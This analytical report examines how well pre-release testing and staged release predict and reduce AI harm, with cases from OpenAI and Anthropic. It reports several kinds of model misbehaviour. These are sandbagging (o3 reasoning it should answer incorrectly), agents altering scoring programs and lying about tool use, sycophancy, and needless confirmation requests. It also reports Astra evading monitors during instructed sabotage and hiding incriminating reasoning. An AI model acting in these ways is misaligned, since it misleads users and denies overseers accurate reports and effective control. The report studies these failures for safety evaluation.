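Adoption of a practice is much weaker evidence that it is useful when firms copy each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm that investigates a practice itself adopts it 60% of the time if it is useful and 40% of the time if it is useless. If nine firms investigate independently and all adopt it, that result is (0.6 / 0.4)^9 ≈ 38 times as likely for a useful practice as for a useless one. If only the first firm investigates and the other eight copy it, the result is only 1.5 times as likely, because the eight copies add no evidence.

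A small firm with no safety staff may still do better by copying a well-run competitor than by inventing its own procedures. But it can easily miss part of what the competitor does. The firm can read in the competitor's published policy that every model is tested, but may not learn that the head of testing once delayed a launch for a month. If testing works only when the head of testing has the power to delay a launch, a firm that copies only the testing will get little from it.

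Differences between firms are weak evidence too. McGee found that firms in different circumstances used different procedures, which Sousa and Voss would call selection fit. He did not measure whether changing procedures reduced the firms' errors or losses. He concludes that the existing procedures of the four unchanged firms were well equipped for AI, but he relies on their employees' word, and nobody he interviewed worked in a risk team.

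The interviewees had doubts about some practices. Every firm using AI relied on people to check it, but four interviewees pointed out that an AI system can fool those people with a convincing but wrong answer. The chief executive of a hedge fund said that organisations often lack a prompt, well-defined process for learning from incidents, with someone responsible for it.

### What people inside companies can know

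Engineers can report whether they ran a test, what it found and whether anyone delayed the launch as a result. They are much less able to say how many people the test saved from harm, and interviewing more of them doesn't solve this problem, because none of them sees what would have happened without the test.

Surveys and interviews are better at identifying places where a safety practice cannot be doing much than places where it works. Staff have little reason to say falsely that they skipped a test, so when they report skipping one, we can be fairly sure that it caught no problems. The prospect of the test may still have done some good. When staff say they ran a test carefully, we still don't know whether it reduced harm.

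The obstacles that developers describe are also good candidates for the feature C in the contingency formula. Researchers could use them to write down predictions before collecting any data on harm. For example, testing should achieve less at companies that cannot find out what their supplier tested, and less when testers have a few days rather than a few months.

Deng and colleagues go further and conclude that success depends less on any single tool than on whether a company also has trained staff, suitable incentives and normal routines that make room for the work. This is close to the configurational view, and it is plausible because interviewees often blamed the lack of these things. But people who lack time and staff will naturally believe that more of both would make their work effective, and researchers would need data on harm to check whether they are right.

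## Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use

Companies try to predict how a model will behave after release by testing it on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, but the released model may answer millions of people. A company can find real faults this way and still be badly wrong about how its product will behave.

Whether tests before release predict behaviour in use is a question of external validity, which *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes as whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which a system will be used. Researchers can study this fairly easily, unlike the effect of testing on harm, by comparing what a test predicted with what the model did after release.

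### Three conditions for a prediction

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from a test. Testers need enough data to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The test inputs have to represent what users will ask the model. The model's good behaviour also has to extend beyond the test items, since the model may only have learned to pass those.

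The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, the chance that none of n independent test prompts gets a harmful answer is (1 − p)^n. The following table gives that chance for three test sizes.

| How often the model fails | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
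| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. If a model passes all 520 AdvBench prompts, its developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. That result is strong evidence against a fault that appears once in 100 prompts, but almost no evidence against one that appears once in 10,000. A service that answered a hundred million requests a day would produce the rarer fault 10,000 times a day.

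Comparing two models takes more data. If a new model fails 0.5% of the time and the old one fails 1% of the time, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and HarmBench, a similar suite with 400 prompts, has a 19% chance. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to raise the chance to 80%. The chances for all eight suites ranged from 15% to 59%, but both extremes come from suites that do not measure harmful answers. One counts how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

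Many prompts in a benchmark are variations on one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between the model's results within a family. With 25 prompts in a family and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

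I. J. Good's proof that free information never hurts assumes that managers know how accurate their tests are. These calculations are one way to find out, but outsiders can rarely do them. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful cases and trials.

To check the second condition, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. The low similarity to real queries is unsurprising, because the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks for comparison. But it means a model's failure rate on these prompts is a poor estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use.

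The third condition fails when a model refuses a request in its familiar wording but complies with the same request in the past tense or another language. It also fails if developers train on published prompts, as some benchmark makers fear they do. Benchmarks are also limited to the risks their makers chose to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks their makers defined in advance.

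Kaur assumed the failure rates, so the percentages for particular benchmarks are only illustrations. But the formulas are standard, and they imply that the first two conditions conflict in practice. Testers use difficult prompts because failures on ordinary prompts are too rare to measure. But the more difficult the prompts, the less we can learn about ordinary use from the failure rate. One way to satisfy both conditions is to test on a very large number of ordinary prompts.

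### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has such prompts in its logs of ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-step method the company's researchers used to forecast a new model's behaviour from these prompts.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
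2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Settle on a way of recognising each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, count misbehaviour in real conversations in exactly the same way, and compare the result with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the replies and labelled the misbehaviour.

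For comparison, they used one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of difficult prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. This test covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, all of them disallowed content. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

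Those percentages represent 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a recorded failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the test predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulation still looks better, but a harder or larger set of prompts about extremism might have closed much of the gap.

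The simulation can also uncover misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and found that their search of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the search.

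Most of the forecasts were retrospective in the same way. The exception was GPT-5.4, for which the researchers registered a first set of forecasts before its release in March 2026. They replaced these after the release, once they had made the simulation more realistic but before they looked at how the model had behaved.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The following table compares some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts with what happened. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

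| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools, but calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. Assuming the same rate of calculator hacking as GPT-5.2's would have been off by a factor of only about three.

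The simulation was more accurate than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The average depends heavily on two common kinds. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. Its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This favours the method, because developers most need a forecast when a new model behaves differently from the old one. But they do not know in advance which rates will change, so they cannot tell when to trust the simulation over the previous rate.

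Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knew only which kinds were common would also have got a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues also investigated why the forecasts failed. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the artificial environment. They then compared those results with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of differences in what users were asking. The artificial environment accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference from the live service, which they have since fixed.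 If they are right, forecasts for later models should be noticeably better.

Even a perfect forecast would predict only what GPT-5 Thinking labels as misbehaviour, which is not the same as harm. If GPT-5 Thinking consistently fails to label some kind of deception, that deception will be missing from both the forecast and the count after release, so the forecast will look accurate.

### Which developers can use the method

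The method needs conversations from a similar earlier deployment. A company launching its first product has none, and old chats are weak evidence of how a model will behave once it can spend a customer's money. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when a model's capabilities suddenly expand. Developers of open-weight models may also lack logs, because other people run the models. A clinic could replay its own staff's questions, but if it had only 3,000 of them, finding no faults would not rule out one that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

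The main study also left out business accounts, companies that connect their own software to the model, and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. It excluded conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. So the best evidence that a test can predict behaviour comes from consumer chat, where a bad reply usually does damage only if a person acts on it. We know less about settings where a model acts for a company.

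Even OpenAI has difficulty detecting very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this in the estimate, but they also want developers to keep using other tests for such failures.

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to the publication of what they wrote. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better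 about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, though it helps to reveal whether the model is being deceptive. For the kinds of misbehaviour where this matters, the average error of forecasts made with WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without the reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance. So an independent researcher could make rough forecasts for a chatbot without the company's help. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether it works as well for other companies' models.

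### Simulating tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent that repairs software may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one session, and those files and computers will have changed by the time anyone replays the session. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked outsiders during an evaluation.

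Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. To make these realistic, they gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. When they replayed real GPT-5.4 sessions with the same model, it also misbehaved about as often as it had originally.

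These are good signs, but they are weaker evidence than a forecast checked after release, and the researchers report such a check only for chat. The researchers also had complete copies of the code involved. A supplier whose customers connect an agent to private databases may not be able to reconstruct nearly as much.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. It might refuse a request it would otherwise accept, or hide an ability it expects the testers to dislike. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

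To measure how easily a model can recognise a test, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py".

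This shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it considers whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers also examined its written reasoning during each task. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, 26.8% in another, and 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure of test awareness that the researchers used, the rates for simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

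It is harder to say how much awareness of being tested changes the results. Models that read GPT-5.2's reasoning judged that this awareness influenced its decisions more often in tests for bad behaviour than in simulated deployments. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that its makers would penalise it for doing too well on physics questions, so it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". But one case does not show how often this happens, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. A better measurement would compare what a model does on the same tasks with and without clues that it is being tested.

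If a model's awareness of being tested distorts results, it should distort them most in tests that look artificial. A deployer that builds tests from its own documents and its customers' real questions would give the model fewer clues than a developer that runs a public benchmark. Deployers may therefore have an advantage here, although they are often worse placed than developers in other respects.

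### The same advice for different people

A test can predict a model's answers perfectly and still give a wrong estimate of the harm they will do, because the harm depends on who reads them. Advice to skip meals to lose weight may be harmless to one person but dangerous to another who has diabetes.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this by putting 48 questions about health and personal finance to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. A judging model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of the invented clients.

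The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. They scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability, so the generic rating was slightly too low for that group.

In real use, people often mention their circumstances and the model can adapt its advice, but this only partly solves the problem. Kempermann and colleagues tested it by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to nearly 4, but was still about a point lower than the rating from a judge who did not see the client's profile. The choice of facts made little difference. The facts that users said they would be most likely to mention were mostly the same as those professionals considered most relevant.

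The main weakness is that no human experts checked the ratings. A judging model may give a lower score when the client is described as poor, ill and lonely, whatever the advice says. Nor did anyone act on the advice, so the study did not measure harm. The exact size of the gap is therefore unreliable, though the gap appeared for all three models and both subjects.

If the direction is right, a developer's average score will be too optimistic for a debt charity that wants to offer the model to its clients. But testing the model on profiles of the charity's own clients might prevent more harm there than testing would at a company whose users are mostly well off.

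### What people do with the answers

Test results can also fail to carry over to real use because people and models communicate badly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read about a patient's symptoms, listed the conditions that might be responsible, and decided what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

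When the researchers gave the models the full description directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

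The transcripts suggest several reasons. Participants often left out important symptoms, and their first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

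The usual tests did not predict this. The models answered most medical exam questions on the same topics correctly, but in several cases where a model scored above 80% on those questions, people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

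All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain may describe their symptoms more fully. But the trial points to a limit of OpenAI's method. Replaying real messages would include cases where people leave out symptoms, but it wouldn't show what they do with the reply, because the simulation stops there.

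Systems that don't hold conversations can also perform differently from one organisation to another. Many American hospitals use software from the company Epic to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers often score such software by the chance that it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of Epic's first version gave scores from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of that range may come from differences in evaluation methods. Still, a hospital that relied on a good score from elsewhere could have ended up with software that predicted sepsis no better than chance.

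The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same formula everywhere, whereas the second is trained on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found scores from 0.82 to 0.92. This looks like an improvement, although the hospitals were not necessarily comparable. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, the software raised many false alarms, and the researchers advised every hospital to test it on its own patients.

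### Testing what a model can do at worst

A defender of universal testing can reply that most of these difficulties concern how often a model misbehaves or how useful it is to ordinary people, while the most important tests before release check whether a model can do something dangerous at all. If testers repeatedly get a model to break into a well-defended computer, the model has that ability whoever uses it next, even if the testers' prompts were not typical.

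This reply is right about tests that find a dangerous ability. If a testing procedure wrongly reports such an ability 1% of the time, then by Kaur's reasoning a reproducible success multiplies the odds that the model has it by up to 100. But a thousand ordinary prompts that produce no dangerous answer provide almost no evidence about what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

When testers find no dangerous ability in a model, the result is stronger evidence if they have shown that their procedure works by trying it on a model known to have the ability. Kaur gives the example of a team that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. According to Kaur, developers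 routinely build models for this kind of check but almost never publish how often their procedure succeeded against them.

A test showing that a model can do something therefore applies to any deployment with at least the same tools and permissions, but a failure to find an ability applies only to deployments no better equipped than the testers were. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools have accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations of agents, and that supplying missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. Agents in cybersecurity tests also kept improving as testers let them generate more text, so a criminal who lets an agent generate more than the testers did might get it to complete tasks it failed in testing.

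Test scores can also overstate an agent's ability. Agents have found the answers to test questions online, and some have altered the scoring program so that it reported success. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want testers to read the records of what an agent did as well as check its score. This takes time and skilled people, so small companies will probably do less of it.

A model's capabilities are also a poor guide to how much harm it will cause. The chatbots in the medical trial could identify the right condition nearly every time, but most people who used them did not. Similarly, an inexperienced criminal might get little help from a model that could seriously help an expert. The developer of a hosted chatbot can combine a worst-case test with a forecast from its logs, then correct the forecast after release. A developer releasing an open-weight model has to rely far more on the worst-case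 test.

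## When staged release reduces harm

Even if a company can forecast a new model's behaviour well from old conversations, it has to check the forecast against what people do with the model itself. In a staged release, it does this by limiting access at first, observing what happens, and then widening or withdrawing access depending on whether the results are acceptable.

### Four conditions

To see what this process needs, we can ask how each step could come to nothing.

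- The harm has to show up at small scale. A thousand people who use a model to write fake product reviews do little visible damage, while ten million might make reviews worthless. Some harms also take longer than the stage lasts, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.
- Someone has to measure the harm. A company that records only how often people use its product will not learn that the product gives them bad advice.
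- The company has to be able to withdraw access. Otherwise, it can discover a fault in the first stage and still be unable to protect the people who already have the model.
- Equal ability must not be freely available elsewhere. Keeping criminals away from one model achieves little if they can download another that is just as good.

When a release is delayed, the availability of other models matters mainly for deliberate misuse, because people who intend harm may look for a substitute. Customers waiting for a new AI travel agent have no reason to seek out another that cancels trips by mistake.

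A small first stage can limit harm even if the company learns nothing from it, but if the company then gives everyone access, it has mostly postponed the harm. Even if all four conditions hold, someone still has to act on what the company learns.

### How large a stage has to be

Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and staff notice a fraction d of the cases. By the same arithmetic as for test prompts, the chance that they notice at least one case in a stage of n conversations is

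1 − (1 − pd)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−pdn)

The following table uses a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

| Conversations in the stage | Expected cases of harm | Chance of noticing one, if staff notice every case | Chance of noticing one, if staff notice one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 30 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A company will probably notice no harm in a stage of 10,000 conversations. To be 95% confident of noticing at least one case, a company that notices only one in ten needs ten times as many conversations as one that notices them all, so about 30 people would be harmed instead of three. A company can therefore spend money on monitoring instead of exposing more people.

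One case may not persuade anyone to stop a release, because it could look like bad luck or a user's mistake. If managers stop the release only after staff notice two cases, the chance that they stop it during a stage of 300,000 conversations is 80% when staff notice every case and less than 4% when staff notice one case in ten.

Staged release finds rare faults faster in services with many users. A service with a hundred million conversations a day could give a new model to 1% of its users and pass 300,000 conversations within eight hours. A clinic with 3,000 conversations a month would need more than eight years to reach that total. The clinic can still use a staged release to catch common faults, but it depends on its supplier to find rare ones. A supplier that collected reports from a hundred such clinics would cover 300,000 conversations in a month.

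### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains fairly frankly how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

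OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who have the old one, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results, despite the testers' unease.

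The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

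Three of the four conditions held reasonably well. OpenAI hosts the model, so it could withdraw the update. Few people would have gone elsewhere to find an equally sycophantic chatbot. The flattery was a general change in manner, so even a small trial almost certainly produced many examples of it. But slower harms, such as emotional dependence, might not have appeared in time.

The A/B test failed to measure sycophancy because it recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured approval more precisely.

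The small first-stage trial may have made the outcome worse by giving false reassurance. OpenAI says it went ahead because of positive signals from the people who had tried the model. Without those signals, it might have given more weight to the testers' doubts, but we don't know what it would have decided.

The full release was also too quick to learn much from. OpenAI took about a day to reach all its users and about three days to recognise the problem. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so if OpenAI had stopped at 1% of users until the Monday, the update would have reached at most about five million people. However, that smaller group would have sent far fewer complaints, so OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem.

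OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems like this one based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

### Publishing a model in stages

If people had been running GPT-4o on their own computers, OpenAI could only have asked them to stop using it. A developer can still stage the release of an open-weight model by holding some of it back.

In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. It feared that people would use the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. In February it published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while looking for signs of misuse and working with outside researchers. By November it had seen no strong evidence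 of misuse.

This may mean that the staging worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies. OpenAI could learn from the smaller versions what kinds of misuse people attempted, though perhaps not how much more they would manage with the largest one. It couldn't take back a version once published, but it could withhold the next one. The restriction became much less effective in August, when two researchers from Brown University trained and published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding.

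A developer could host a model for a few months before publishing its parameters. The developer should then be able to find faults that appear in ordinary use by reading the logs, and repair them. But the developer would learn much less about what people will do once they can retrain the model and remove its refusals.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, took these differences into account in its October 2023 guidance on deploying large models. The recommendations vary with the model's abilities and with the form of release, from publishing the parameters to keeping the model inside the company. For the most capable models, the Partnership favoured starting with restricted access and widening it in stages before the developer considers publishing the parameters. The guidance follows the contingency view, and it fits the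 survey of the same year in which experts supported staged release less strongly than testing. But it rests on its drafters' judgment, since nobody had measured the effect of staging in each setting.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted access to a model because it was too good at breaking into computers. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

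This release had a different purpose from an ordinary staged release. Anthropic already believed the model was dangerous in the wrong hands. It wanted the partners to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, and it wanted time to develop safeguards. Such a head start can reduce harm even if the first stage reveals nothing new about the model, but the benefit depends heavily on how long attackers have to wait for an equivalent one.

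According to the first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

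Access then widened in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What Anthropic required or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Each had to meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5 | An older model answered most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology |
| 21 August | Business customers, through a scanning tool | Users received findings and suggested patches but could not give the model instructions of their own |
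| 6 October | Security professionals who applied and qualified | Three levels of access for different kinds of work |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) describe the June steps, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the August step.

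A week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It explained that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. It seems to have given up some precision to release Fable 5. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quotes the company as saying that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they would trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

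Anthropic has since relaxed these blocks. By 10 November it had released Fable 5.2, which in early testing blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, the company has become better at telling attackers from defenders, which would have been hard to learn without real users. But fewer blocks can also mean that more attacks get through, so to check the claim, outsiders would need to know how much misuse each version missed.

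Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview soon after its launch despite the restriction, though not to carry out cyberattacks (Fortune, 2026). Events after June showed that a hosted model can still be withdrawn. The US government ordered a suspension of all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

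The same page says that Anthropic normally keeps usage data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. But some vetted security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping any of their data are exempt for now. The exemption probably makes it harder to investigate misuse by people with access to some of the model's most dangerous abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made most of its changes to GPT-6 Astra before any customer had it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an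 earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model mid-task.

The stricter of the release's two restrictions covered advanced cybersecurity work, which was open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would monitor this group and expand access once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". Outsiders cannot easily check this standard. It would have been easier to hold the company to a published limit, such as a maximum number of confirmed attempts at misuse.

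The other restriction applied to Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards on, and it lasted only days. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users would have it "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It began to reach Business and Pro customers a day later (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to subscribers who were still waiting, and the company offered them extra usage as compensation (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). Subscribers on the $20 plan began to get it within days of the launch (Digital Trends, *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*).

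OpenAI could still have stopped if something had gone badly wrong on the first day. But it had announced the next stage before seeing any results from the first, and its customers were pressing it to hurry, so those results probably had little influence on the decision to widen the release.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without being caught, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. The company found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a staged release of an agent is only as informative as the monitoring, so a company has to check its monitors again with each new model,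 even if they were reliable last year.

### How much time restriction buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be higher than the older leader's. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

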